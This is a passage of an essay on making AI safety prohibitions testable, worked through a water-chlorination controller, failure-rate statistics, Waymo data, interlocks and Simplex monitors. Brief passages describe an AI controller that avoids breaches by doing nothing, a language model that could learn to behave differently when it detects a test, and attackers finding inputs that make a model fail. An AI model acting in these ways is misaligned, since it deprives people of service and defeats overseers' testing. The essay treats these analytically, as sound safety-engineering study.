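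The tank provides 72 minutes of contact at full flow, if all the water takes the same time to cross it. A residual of 1.0 mg/L is therefore enough at 20 °C. At 10 °C, the controller has to raise it to about 2.2 mg/L. At 0.5 °C, even 3.0 mg/L, the highest residual in the tables, would need 105 minutes, so the works would have to slow the water down. At 2.0 mg/L, the water would need 143 minutes, which means cutting the flow to about 250 cubic metres an hour, half of full flow.

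The legal minimum of 0.2 mg/L guarantees little, because at that concentration and 0.5 °C the same disinfection would take nearly 20 hours. A treatment plant that filters its water needs less disinfection, since the parasites it filters out count towards the 99.9%.

The maker of this controller could therefore claim that it keeps the water within limits at flows up to 500 cubic metres an hour, at 10 °C or warmer, at a pH of 7.5 or lower, and with a working analyser. Outside those conditions, the controller needs a different instruction, such as handing control to the operator. Writing the conditions down matters particularly for an AI controller that learned from past data, because if the data all came from summer, its behaviour in January is unknown.

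### The test and the response

Once the limits and operating conditions are set, a tester can connect the controller to a simulated waterworks and check its commands. In one run, the flow drops from 500 to 100 cubic metres an hour. In another, the river cools from 20 °C to 10 °C, and the tester times how long the controller takes to raise the dose. The controller fails if it exceeds 4 grams per cubic metre without approval or misses a deadline. It is a separate and harder problem to determine how many runs would prove a low failure rate.

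Some runs should include false readings. If the analyser drifts and shows 0.3 mg/L when the true residual is 1.2, a controller that follows its instructions perfectly will keep adding chlorine. Leveson and Thomas list wrong, late and missing feedback as forms of this problem, along with feedback that the controller misinterprets.

Existing rules cover part of this risk. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a water treatment plant must normally check a continuous chlorine analyser against a sample taken by hand at least every five days. If the analyser fails, staff may instead take samples by hand every four hours for up to five working days. Readings four hours apart may be enough for an operator, but not for a controller that depends on continuous readings. The controller should stop adjusting the dose when it loses the analyser's readings, and the tester should check that it does.

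The requirement also has to specify what happens after a breach. In STPA's standard form for this, something must detect the hazard if it occurs and limit the loss. The Code of Federal Regulations offers two options to waterworks that do not filter their water. They can install backup equipment, including an auxiliary power supply and an alarm, to keep the chlorine flowing, or they can shut off the water automatically whenever the chlorine residual falls below 0.2 mg/L, perhaps with a device separate from the AI controller. The state can rule out the automatic shut-off if it would create an unreasonable health risk or interfere with firefighting.

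### A controller that does nothing

A system can obey a prohibition by not doing its job. For example, a surgical robot that never moves will never cut an artery. Similarly, a waterworks that supplies no water will never supply water with too little chlorine. An AI controller trained only to avoid breaching the chlorine rule might therefore learn to close the works whenever there was the slightest doubt about water quality, which would leave the town without water.

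The distinction between safety and liveness properties in computer science explains the problem. Leslie Lamport introduced it in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977). A *safety property* holds if something bad never happens, and a *liveness property* holds if something good eventually happens. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider made the distinction exact in *Defining Liveness* (1985) by treating a run of a system as an infinite sequence of states and a property as the set of runs that satisfy it.

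- P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P. In other words, a violation happens by some definite moment, and nothing afterwards can undo it.
- P is a liveness property if every finite beginning has some continuation that puts the whole run in P. However badly things have gone so far, the good thing could still happen.

Alpern and Schneider proved that every property of this kind is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. A specification with only safety properties can therefore leave out something important, such as whether people receive water.

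The distinction also affects testing. "The dose never exceeds 4 grams per cubic metre" is a safety property, and one bad command is enough to show a violation. "The works eventually restores the supply" is a liveness property, and no finite test can show that it is false, because the supply might still return after the test ends. Adding a deadline solves this problem. "The works restores the supply within two hours" can be shown false once two hours have passed, so it is formally a safety property, even though it requires action. The legal minimum for chlorine is also a safety property because it has a four-hour time limit.

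The controller therefore also needs a requirement to supply water, with a minimum flow and a deadline. For example, it might have to keep the flow at or above 250 cubic metres an hour and correct any shortfall within 30 minutes, unless the operator decides otherwise. A controller that does nothing would then fail the test. STPA can also produce this requirement, because failing to give a command is one of its four categories of unsafe control action, but only if the analyst listed a town without water among the losses.

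This objection only partly applies to the op-ed's list, because an idle controller would break the rule against crashing the supply of water, power or food. It applies more to patients, markets and fires, where doing nothing often looks like compliance.

A duty to supply water can also conflict with disinfection requirements. When the river is at 0.5 °C and the town needs 400 cubic metres an hour, the works cannot both meet demand and achieve the required disinfection with a residual of 2.0 mg/L. The standard must state in advance which requirement takes priority. For example, it could require the works to keep supplying water and tell people to boil it.

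### Who decides how much risk to tolerate?

Tolerable risk is the risk that a society accepts in a particular context, usually because removing it would cost too much or cause other harm. Drinking-water law is a clear example of how "never" becomes a rate. The US Code of Federal Regulations sets a health goal of zero for *Giardia* and viruses, which is not enforceable, and requires treatment plants to remove or inactivate 99.9% of *Giardia* and 99.99% of viruses. If 10,000 *Giardia* parasites come in with the river water, the rule allows ten to get through alive. A plant that does not filter its water is also allowed to miss the disinfection target on one day each month.

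Engineers accept a rate partly because they cannot reach zero. More chlorine and longer contact time reduce the number of surviving germs but cannot guarantee that none survive, and no amount of sampling could prove that none did. Chlorine also reacts with matter in the water to form byproducts that may harm health. US law limits these too, to 0.080 mg/L for trihalomethanes and 0.060 mg/L for five haloacetic acids. A controller that raised the dose to try to kill every germ could exceed those limits.

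The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets the federal limits for drinking water. EPA (2020) defined the ceiling for a disinfectant as the level that may not be exceeded "without an unacceptable possibility of adverse health effects". Toxicologists can estimate that possibility, but calling it unacceptable is a judgement about how much risk people should have to accept. The agency also sets a health goal, the level at which it expects no health effects. For chlorine, the goal and the ceiling are both 4 mg/L. For arsenic, the goal is zero but the ceiling is 0.010 mg/L, so the EPA knowingly allows some risk.

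States also make some of these choices. They decide whether an automatic shut-off is too dangerous for a particular town, and they write their own drinking-water rules. Colorado's rules, included in a collection from the Pennsylvania Department of Environmental Protection, repeat the federal minimum of 0.2 mg/L and the four-hour limit.

STPA does not specify who should choose the losses or the tolerable rate. Leveson and Thomas allow managers, regulators or customers to define the losses. Their method considers the worst case but not its likelihood, so the tolerable rate has to come from somewhere else. The company running the waterworks should not set that rate alone, because it saves money on chlorine and staff while the residents get ill.

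When an AI system replaces a conventional controller, a regulator must again decide how often the system may breach the limits, because "Don't crash the water supply" doesn't specify a rate. The regulator could require the new system to breach them no more often than the old one, or could demand a tenfold improvement before accepting a technology that is harder to inspect.

A calculated failure rate can also make a system seem safer than it is. Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft battery whose manufacturer calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours. In 2013, two of these batteries malfunctioned within two weeks.

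### How well the op-ed's items translate

A prohibition translates well into a testable requirement if it leads to a state that testers can measure, that the system's designers can influence, and that someone has the authority to limit. Wallis's rule about water meets all three conditions, at least for contamination. Testers can measure the chlorine concentration, the controller directly affects it, and regulators set the legal limits long ago.

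A ban on causing fires is nearly as easy to turn into a testable requirement when the system is one appliance. The hazard might be a battery or a surface above a certain temperature, which a laboratory can test much as it tests a pressure cooker. Protecting the neighbourhood is harder because the spread of a fire depends on wind and other people's buildings, so an appliance standard can at best make the first fire less likely. "Don't burn down the planet" does not translate into a hazard for any ordinary product. If it refers to climate change, the harm comes from countless machines that may all be working normally, so a limit on total emissions would make more sense than a limit on each machine's behaviour.

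How a prohibition on harming patients becomes a testable requirement depends on the device. An infusion pump, which delivers a drug at a set rate, resembles the chlorine pump. But a scan-reading system only gives advice, so the hazard has to be something like a missed tumour, and the limit on misses has to allow for how many tumours doctors miss.

Power, food and financial markets are harder still. An engineer can write limits for one grid controller or trading program, but many systems that each stay within their limits can together cause a disaster. Leveson and Thomas describe a small example from the ferries of Washington state. A car rental company had installed an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off, as every parked car on a ferry does. The device disabled the rental cars on board, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived.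 STPA can find interactions like this, but somebody has to analyse the ferry and the cars together, and a market or food supply chain may have nobody in charge of the whole.

Some privacy requirements are ordinary safety constraints that are easy to test, such as "Do not send a patient's record to anyone who lacks permission." It is harder to test whether an AI system reveals a secret through patterns in its answers, without sending the record, because a tester has to compare what the system does with and without the secret. *Hyperproperties* (Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider, 2010) formalizes such requirements, which concern sets of runs rather than any single run.

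Discrimination, a human rights issue that AI rules often focus on, has a similar structure. One rejected loan application is little evidence of discrimination until the tester sees what happens to a similar applicant of another race. Testers can make such comparisons, but someone has to decide which applicants count as similar and how large a difference is too large. Other rights, such as freedom of expression, often require a court to weigh one person's interests against another's. Engineers can write rules that support those rights, but they cannot reduce the rights to a numerical limit like 4 mg/L.

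The op-ed's demands for oversight and instant remediation can be written as duties with deadlines. "Proper oversight" might mean that an operator responds to every alarm within five minutes, and analysts can use STPA to examine the operator's actions under the same four categories as the controller's. "Instant" remediation also needs a specific time limit, although some harm will be beyond remedy by then, for example if people have already drunk contaminated water.

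## How much evidence shows that a system will not cause a rare harm?

The tester who connects the chlorine controller to a simulated waterworks must decide how many runs are enough. Suppose the flow drops on 1,000 simulated nights and the controller cuts the dose correctly every time. A controller that overdosed the town on one such night in 10,000 would still pass this test about nine times out of ten.

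Statisticians deal with this by asking how high the failure rate could be before a clean result became surprising. Let p be the chance of failure in one trial. Assume that p stays the same throughout and that the trials are independent, so the result of one does not affect another. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. By convention, a result is surprising if it would happen less than 5% of the time, so the highest plausible p satisfies

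(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. Therefore n × p ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

By the *rule of three*, after n trials without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. For the 1,000 nights, the bound is 0.3%, which still allows about one overdose a year if the flow drops every night.

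Suppose the regulator wants no more than one failure in a million demands, where a demand is an occasion on which the system has to act. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) uses this figure as an example of what engineers mean by "rarely". Setting 3/n equal to one in a million gives three million trials without a failure. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 million trials, and the tester also has to explain the failure.

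For a system that runs all the time, the tester counts hours instead. A limit of one failure in 100 million hours requires 300 million hours without a failure, which would take one device about 34,000 years. A thousand devices running at once would still need 34 years.

### Safety integrity levels

Engineers already classify safety functions by how rarely they fail. A safety function is an action whose only job is to prevent or limit harm, such as an emergency stop. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs), and SIL 4 is the strictest. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, explains that the measure is the probability of failure on demand if the function has to act once a year or less, and the number of dangerous failures per hour if it has to act more often or continuously.

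For each level, the table adds the clean record needed to show, by the rule of three, that a function meets the level's most lenient rate.

| Level | Failures on demand | Clean demands needed | Dangerous failures per hour | Clean time needed on one device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 30 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 300 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million | 340 years |
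| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion | 34,000 years |

To choose a level, engineers compare how often the harm would occur without the safety function with the tolerated rate. Suppose the AI controller lets the chlorine fall below the legal minimum once every two years, and the regulator will accept one such lapse reaching the town every 500 years. The automatic shut-off may then fail on at most one demand in 250, which is SIL 2. By the rule of three, demonstrating this takes 750 shut-offs without a failure, which a tester could probably complete in a week or two. The tester could never demonstrate the failure rate required of a continuous SIL 4 function.

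HSE limits the reliability that a plant operator may claim. The best allowed claim is one dangerous failure in a billion hours for a continuous system, and one in 100,000 hours (about 11 years) for a controller without safety status. HSE typically assumes that a person responding to an alarm will fail one time in ten, or one in a hundred with exceptional care over alarms and training. The op-ed's "proper oversight" therefore contributes only a little toward a requirement of one in a million.

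Makers get products certified to the higher levels without waiting 34,000 years by relying heavily on development practices that the standard makes stricter as the level rises. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, call this a reasonable way to get good results but no guarantee of them. They found it "astonishing" that users of IEC 61508 still did not agree on what following the practices for a given level proved about the finished system. The current edition dates from 2010. According to IEC (2026), voting on a third edition, whose scope also mentions AI, closed on 13 November 2026.

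### The limits of testing, as of 1993

Two papers from 1993 explain why testing alone cannot support the strictest claims about software. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers an aviation requirement of a one in a billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy of such a system until it failed would take ten billion hours on average, or 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait for the first failure to 114 years, but one failure is too few for a good estimate.

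The requirement is not absurd, because even at a rate of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one over 30 years (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*). An aircraft also has many critical systems, each with its own chance of failing.

Programmers fix faults as they find them during a test, so the software becomes more reliable, but the improvement slows as testing continues. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures and 6,380 units of running time, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units. After 130 failures and 74,364 units, it was 1,054. Nearly twelve times as much testing had made the system less than four times as reliable. Improvement slows because the frequent faults show up first,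 leaving the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

Butler and Finelli projected a similar trend for another program. It would reach their target after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Both calculations are optimistic because they assume that every repair works. A repair can introduce a new fault worse than the old one, and testing can rule that out only through another long run without failures.

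Another idea is to have three teams write the program separately and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in a million executions, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together about three times in a trillion. At one execution a second, that is roughly one system failure in 100 million hours, with no need for a long test. But Nancy Leveson, who later developed STPA, and John Knight ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independent failures would produce. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one team's program fail is more likely to make another's fail too.

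Littlewood and Strigini also asked how likely a particular system with a clean record is to keep running without failure. For an observer with no prior knowledge, the chance that the system survives a further time t after a failure-free period t₀ is t₀/(t + t₀). A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has only even odds of running another 1,000 without failing. An observer who wants even odds of a million failure-free hours, but will test for only a thousand, must already have roughly that much confidence in the system before testing begins.

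The one realistic way to complete this many hours of testing is to simulate them faster than real time. Suppose the chlorine controller gives one command a minute and each command counts as a separate trial. The 300 million hours then contain 18 billion commands. If the simulation needs a tenth of a second for each, the test takes 57 years on one computer or three weeks on a thousand. Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged in 2011 that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. But the simulation may be wrong, and so may the program that marks the controller's answers right or wrong. A simulated river has only the storms and spills that somebody programmed into it. If the real river produces something else once in 10 million hours, the 300 million simulated hours cannot show what the controller will do then.

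### What a large fleet can establish

Real operation avoids that doubt, and a large fleet builds up mileage quickly. Waymo, for example, publishes both the crashes and the mileage of its driverless taxis. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in the Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta areas. At the rate for human drivers in the same places, its cars would have been in about 1,020 crashes that injured someone. They were in about 180, which is 82% fewer. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the human rate predicts about 58, and Waymo's cars were in 3. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

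With 180 crashes counted, luck cannot plausibly explain a gap of more than 800. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 2026) reports similar evidence from an independent study. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers and 68% fewer crashes of the kind that a person would normally report to the police.

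That comparison took some judgement because driverless car companies report scrapes that most people would never mention. The researchers read the descriptions of 736 crashes and kept only the 22% that they thought a reasonable person would have reported. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) adds that the cars often drive empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that crashes that set off an airbag, which do not depend on whether anyone was sitting in its car, also fell by 82%. This is a good reply, and I see no reason in the data to doubt that the cars injure people much less often than human drivers do on the streets they use.

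There is much less evidence about rarer harms. Waymo's cars had no serious crashes in three of the five areas, so the rule of three applies directly. The rates are in serious crashes per million miles.

| Area | Driverless miles | Upper bound from the rule of three | Human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

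In Los Angeles, the clean record is strong evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers. In Austin, the evidence barely passes a 95% test and would fail a slightly stricter one. In Atlanta, it fails the 95% test, because a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had a clean record about 15% of the time.

Deaths are even rarer, and Waymo does not report them separately because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison. Even if nobody had died in 271 million miles, the rule of three would only put the rate of fatal crashes below about 1.1 per 100 million miles, close to the death rate on American roads as a whole.

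At an average of 20 miles an hour, the same mileage comes to about 14 million hours. If the fleet had never caused a particular harm in that time, the record would support a claim that the harm occurs at most about once in 4.5 million hours. That rate is within safety integrity level (SIL) 2, two levels short of SIL 4.

Waymo can provide as much evidence of safety as it does partly because human drivers crash so often. Littlewood and Strigini similarly argued in 1993 that human surgeons fail often enough that even a moderately dependable surgical robot could reduce the risk. A rule that an AI system must do better than what it replaces is therefore practical for driving, but it is much harder to check at a waterworks whose old controller has not failed in 20 years.

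### What breaks the calculation for AI

All these figures assume that future trials will resemble past ones. Littlewood and Strigini warned that nobody knew how to convert a reliability figure for one environment into a figure for another. Waymo's results cover surface streets in cities with little snow. The IIHS study also excluded freeways, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. IIHS found that Waymo's cars had 76% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

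This problem is worse for AI than for ordinary software. An engineer can read a conventional controller's code to see whether it uses the water temperature, but cannot do this with an opaque model, so nobody can say in advance which changes in the surroundings will matter.

Correlated failures make a test look larger than it is. Suppose a tester writes 300 scenarios for the chlorine controller and has a computer produce 10,000 slight variations of each. That makes three million trials, but if the controller handles all the variations of a scenario in the same way, the tester has really run 300. The bound is then 1 in 100 rather than 1 in a million. A thousand waterworks that use one model collect operating experience a thousand times faster than one would, but they may all misread the same kind of sensor fault. A second model that checks the first offers less protection than it seems to if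 both learned from similar data, because both may fail on the same inputs, as Knight and Leveson's programs did.

Strictly, a new version of a model is a new system with no record, so updates raise the question of when to restart the count. Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases. It argues that this is normal in vehicle safety research, that recent miles dominate the total anyway, and that smaller groups would give weaker statistics. Those are fair reasons for pooling miles to measure the service's overall record, but they do not show that the latest release is safe. Waymo (2026) counted more than 220 million miles through March, so the fleet had added about 50 million in three months. If the company replaced its software every quarter, a clean record for one version could show that serious crashes were rarer than with human drivers, but it could show almost nothing about deaths.

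The calculation does not hold against an attacker, because attackers do not choose inputs at random. Suppose one input in 10 billion makes a model open the wrong valve. Three million random trials will almost certainly miss it, and it may never come up in ordinary use. Someone who finds that input by searching can send it every day, and the probability of failure on those demands is 100%. According to IEC's description of its scope, the new edition of IEC 61508 covers malicious action only in its requirements for hazard and risk analysis and leaves the rest to separate security standards.

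A system may also behave differently when it detects a test. Volkswagen's engineers programmed their cars to do this, but a language model could learn to do it in training without anyone intending it, since test questions often look different from real requests. In that case, even a large number of trials without a failure shows only that failures are rare during tests. Testers can make the trials more realistic or compare them with records of real use. For the rarest harms, though, those records are too short to show a low enough failure rate under the rule of three.

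### What a safety case adds

If nobody can observe enough trials, confidence has to come partly from other sources. A *safety case*, also called an assurance case, is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. For the chlorine controller, the top claim might be that no dose exceeds 4 grams per cubic metre of flow without the operator's approval. The argument could be that a short piece of ordinary code checks every command before it reaches the pump. The evidence would be an inspection of that code, tests of the pump and a maintenance record for the flow meter.

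Waymo uses a safety framework and a safety case to decide whether to release new software. It uses crash figures as a check afterwards, and says they are not meant to establish what counts as "safe enough". This approach is sensible, but it means that an outsider who wants to know whether next month's software is safe has to judge the argument for its safety as well as the crash record.

A safety case can combine kinds of evidence that are each too weak alone, but this helps only to a limited extent. Littlewood and Strigini calculated how much confidence a developer's good record justifies in its next system. If a method has produced a sufficiently reliable system n times out of n, and the observer knew nothing beforehand, the chance that it will succeed next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, there is still a one in twelve chance that the next system falls short. Adding a long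 test without failures strengthens the evidence, but not by the several orders of magnitude that the strictest requirements need.

Safety cases for the most critical conventional systems depend on a nearly complete understanding of how the system works and what could go wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this infeasible for AI at present. They would rather put little trust in the AI component and surround it with simpler systems that engineers can understand. Engineers then have to show only that the simpler systems will catch the AI's mistakes. This works well for enforcing a dose limit but less well for a car, because a safety system that has to notice pedestrians probably needs machine learning itself.

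A safety case also depends on its writers having thought of the right hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that analysts often miss some because they draw the boundary of the system too narrowly. Researchers who applied STPA to a machine-learning system that monitors prescriptions found previously missed hazards in its social setting.

### What a proof adds, and what it assumes

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a precise specification. One proof can cover every possible input, which no number of trials can do. Suppose the code sends the pump either the AI controller's output or 4 grams per cubic metre of measured flow, whichever is smaller. The dose sent to the pump can then never exceed that limit, even if an attacker chose the inputs or the model can detect that it is being tested.

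The proof's main assumption is that the measured flow is accurate. If the meter shows 500 cubic metres an hour when the real flow is 100, the code will allow 2,000 grams of chlorine an hour, and the water could contain 20 mg/L even though the proof is correct. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that a proof applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, not to the product in the real world. They also worried about mistakes in the proofs. Software that checks every step has made that a much smaller concern, but it cannot check whether the flow meter works.

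It is also easier to prove a claim about the dose than to prove that the controller always disinfects the water, which would require equations for how the river, the tank and the chlorine behave. "Guaranteed safe AI", which a group including Russell and Bengio proposed in 2024, would attempt this harder kind of proof using three parts: a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings; a *safety specification*, which states which outcomes are acceptable; and a *verifier*, which produces a proof, or at least a provable limit on the probability of harm. The guarantee would cover effects in the world, so long as the world model is accurate enough.

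Bloomfield and Rushby call such proposals speculative. Writing the proof may turn out to be the smaller obstacle, since AI systems are becoming good at mathematics, but someone still has to establish that the world model is right. Checking it against observations is again limited by the rule of three, because events that happen once in 100 million hours are hardly ever in the data. A defender could answer that the model need not be exact. It can allow for a wider range of behaviour than anything seen so far, and a monitor can hand control to a simple backup when the readings leave that range. This is a good answer where a safe backup exists and the range is narrow enough to be useful.

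How well this answer works depends on the function. Chemists understand chlorine in a tank well enough to publish tables of contact times, and an engineer could add a wide safety margin to those times. A model of a patient's response to a drug would be much less certain, and the margin might have to be so wide that the system could hardly treat anyone. In a financial market, other traders react to what the system does, and some would study its world model for weaknesses to exploit.

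## Can a separate safety device enforce the limit, in plants and in robots?

The code that caps the chlorine dose works no matter how badly the AI controller behaves, because every command to the pump must pass through it. Factories and chemical plants have long used similar devices. A complicated controller runs the process, and a separate, much simpler device overrides it at a set limit.

This arrangement also reduces the evidence needed. If the shut-off misses at most one lapse in 250, the AI controller at the waterworks can lapse as often as once every two years and still meet the limit. Six waterworks could demonstrate that rate by running for a year without a lapse. The controller's quality still matters, because one that lapsed every year would need a shut-off twice as reliable. The calculation assumes that whatever makes the controller fail does not also disable the shut-off.

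### How an interlock works

An *interlock* is a device that forces or blocks an action whenever a set condition holds, such as the switch that turns off a microwave oven when someone opens the door. At the waterworks, an interlock against weak disinfection could work like this:

1. A chlorine analyser at the tank outlet, separate from the one that the AI controller uses, measures the residual.
2. A relay or a small programmable unit compares the reading with a fixed threshold.
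3. If the reading is below the threshold, the unit cuts the electricity that holds the outlet valve open, and a spring closes the valve.
4. The valve stays shut until a person has found the cause and reset the unit.

The AI controller has no connection through which it could change the threshold or reopen the valve. The spring also shuts the valve if the power fails or a wire breaks, so many faults in the interlock interrupt the supply instead of letting bad water through. A jammed valve or an analyser that reads too high is more dangerous, because staff may not notice the fault until the next lapse. They therefore have to test the whole chain regularly.

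The threshold must be above the legal minimum of 0.2 mg/L because the residual can keep falling while the device responds. Suppose the analyser takes two minutes to register a change, the valve takes one minute to close, and mixing in the tank limits the residual's fall to 0.02 mg/L a minute. The residual can then drop by another 0.06 mg/L before the valve shuts, so the threshold has to be at least 0.26 mg/L. Setting it much higher would cause needless shutdowns, which may tempt staff to bypass the device.

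*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the same point with a car that must not hit a wall. A car two feet from the wall at 100 miles an hour has not yet broken the rule, but no driver could keep it from hitting the wall. The device has to act while braking can still prevent the crash. At speed v and braking rate a, the car's stopping distance is v²/(2a). At 100 miles an hour (about 45 metres per second) and a braking rate of 8 metres per second squared, that is about 125 metres.

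An interlock can also work alongside an AI system that controls nothing. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, designed such a setup for refuelling ships with compressed hydrogen. If hydrogen leaks, the AI system estimates the size of the leak and forecasts how the cloud will spread, so that operators can respond early. A conventional emergency shutdown closes the valves and stops the pumps when the gas reaches the lowest concentration that can burn, about 4% in air. A bad forecast might lead operators to act unnecessarily, but it cannot block the shutdown.

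The design has two weak points. A threshold below 4% would be safer, because gas around the sensor can catch fire at 4% and closing the valves does not remove what has leaked. The AI system and the shutdown also use the same sensors, so one faulty sensor could give both a wrong reading.

### Switching to a simpler controller

The shut-off protects the town from bad water by cutting off its supply. An arrangement called *Simplex* instead keeps the plant running by handing control to a simpler controller. Crenshaw (2008) traces the idea to a 2001 paper by computer scientist Lui Sha, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". The Boeing 777, for example, has a sophisticated flight controller developed for that aircraft and a secondary one that uses control laws from the older 747.

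A Simplex system has a high-performance controller that engineers don't fully trust, a simple backup that they can analyse, and a monitor that selects which one is in control. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) built one around a neural network that moves a motor-driven arm to keep the freely swinging pole at its end upright.

Every two milliseconds, the monitor takes the angles and speeds of the pole and the arm, written together as x, and calculates an instability index:

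V = xᵀPx

The matrix P depends on the pendulum and the backup controller. V is zero when everything is upright and still. Nesti and colleagues chose P so that, according to their equations, the backup can recover the pole from any state where V is below 1. The switching rule is then short:

- While V is below 1, the neural network controls the motor.
- When V reaches 1, the backup takes over.
- The network gets control back only once V has fallen below 0.1.

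The gap between 1 and 0.1 keeps the system from switching back and forth between the network and the backup. The monitor also switches to the backup if the network's commands arrive late, which could have happened, since the slowest of 10,000 measured round trips took 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available. When someone pushed the pole, the network started to lose control of it, the backup brought it upright, and the network then took over again.

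The boundary at V = 1 depends on what the backup can do, not on the neural network. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers can therefore change the main controller without reverifying the safety mechanism. That would help a maker who releases a new model every few months. The protection also holds against attackers, as long as they cannot reach the monitor.

The short rule does not fully guarantee recovery, because one very bad command could carry the pole from inside the boundary to an unrecoverable state before the next check. A monitor can prevent this by predicting the next state, but Nesti and colleagues left the prediction out because of limited time and computing power. They argued that their boundary was cautious and reported that the problem never occurred in their experiments. They also sampled states along the boundary while varying the pendulum's properties by 5% and found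 none from which the backup would fail, though they acknowledge that sampling is not absolute proof.

A pendulum also has well-known equations and only four quantities to track. The same team used distance-based safety zones for a small rover that had to drive down a corridor with obstacles, because it is hard to write equations that include every danger the rover might meet.

At the waterworks, the backup could be a fixed dose of 2 grams of chlorine per cubic metre of flow. The monitor would switch to it if the residual strayed too far from its target, and the interlock would remain in case the backup also failed. The town would keep its water in most failures of the AI controller, but the backup would waste some chlorine when the river was clean and could not adapt when the river was unusually dirty.

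### Can AI be part of the safety device?

Safety engineers have mostly kept AI out of safety devices. IEC 61508, the standard that defines safety integrity levels (SILs), lists AI as "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above, according to *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (Sovrano and Masetti, 2022). The paper says AI may make it harder to show that software meets its specification, behaves predictably and is simple enough to understand and test. It reports similar restrictions in standards for railways, machinery and nuclear plants. The main exception was the car industry's ISO 26262, which did not mention AI.

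Sovrano and Masetti call this practically a ban, which is a little too strong. A developer may use a technique that is not recommended, but has to justify it and get the assessor's agreement. The entry also concerns AI that corrects faults while a program runs, and was not written with today's neural networks in mind. Still, few companies would want to argue this with an assessor. Sovrano and Masetti expected a revised or replacement standard by 2024 that would probably open the way to AI, but voting on the third edition of IEC 61508 closed only in November 2026.

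ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, gives more detailed guidance but, as a technical report, sets no requirements. It classifies an AI system in two ways. The first, *usage level*, describes how close the system is to the safety function. At level A1, the AI makes automated decisions within the safety function, while at level D it has no part in the safety function and cannot interfere with it. Flehmig and colleagues put their hydrogen forecaster at level D.

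The *technology class* describes how well existing safety methods work on the AI. Engineers can fully develop and review a Class I system with those methods, a Class II system only partly, and a Class III system not at all. At usage level D, the class hardly matters, because ordinary safety devices control the risk. TR 5469 also suggests three architectures for containing an AI component: a non-AI backup, a supervisor that restricts the AI to safe actions, and several AI components that vote. The backup is close to Simplex, and the cap on the chlorine dose is an example of a supervisor. Voting gives the least assurance, because similar models tend to fail together.

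ISO and IEC are writing requirements in a technical specification, TS 22440. BSI, the British standards body, explains that they started it because existing safety standards do not fully cover AI. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body, says Part 1 will cover AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect against an AI system's mistakes, and AI that helps engineers develop safety functions. Under the draft, developers are to measure an AI component's performance statistically, using representative data and stating confidence levels, and to monitor it for deterioration after installation, according to a conference report from IET, a British engineering institution.

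ISO/IEC TS 22440 is not finished. Voting on the committee draft of Part 3, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026. In October 2026, Flehmig and colleagues still described TS 22440 as a committee draft and wrote that no standard existed for putting AI into safety-critical systems. A manufacturer who wants to use AI in a safety function can therefore follow the available advice, but there are no agreed requirements yet.

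One reason to want such requirements is that a relay can compare a chlorine reading with a number but cannot find a person in a camera image. Kindermann (2025), the head of functional safety at a German sensor company, described the dilemma for engineers in a mailing-list post, *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*. If an accident happened now, people would ask why he had taken the risk of using AI, but one day they might ask why he had not used AI that would have prevented it.

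### Advice for operators of critical infrastructure

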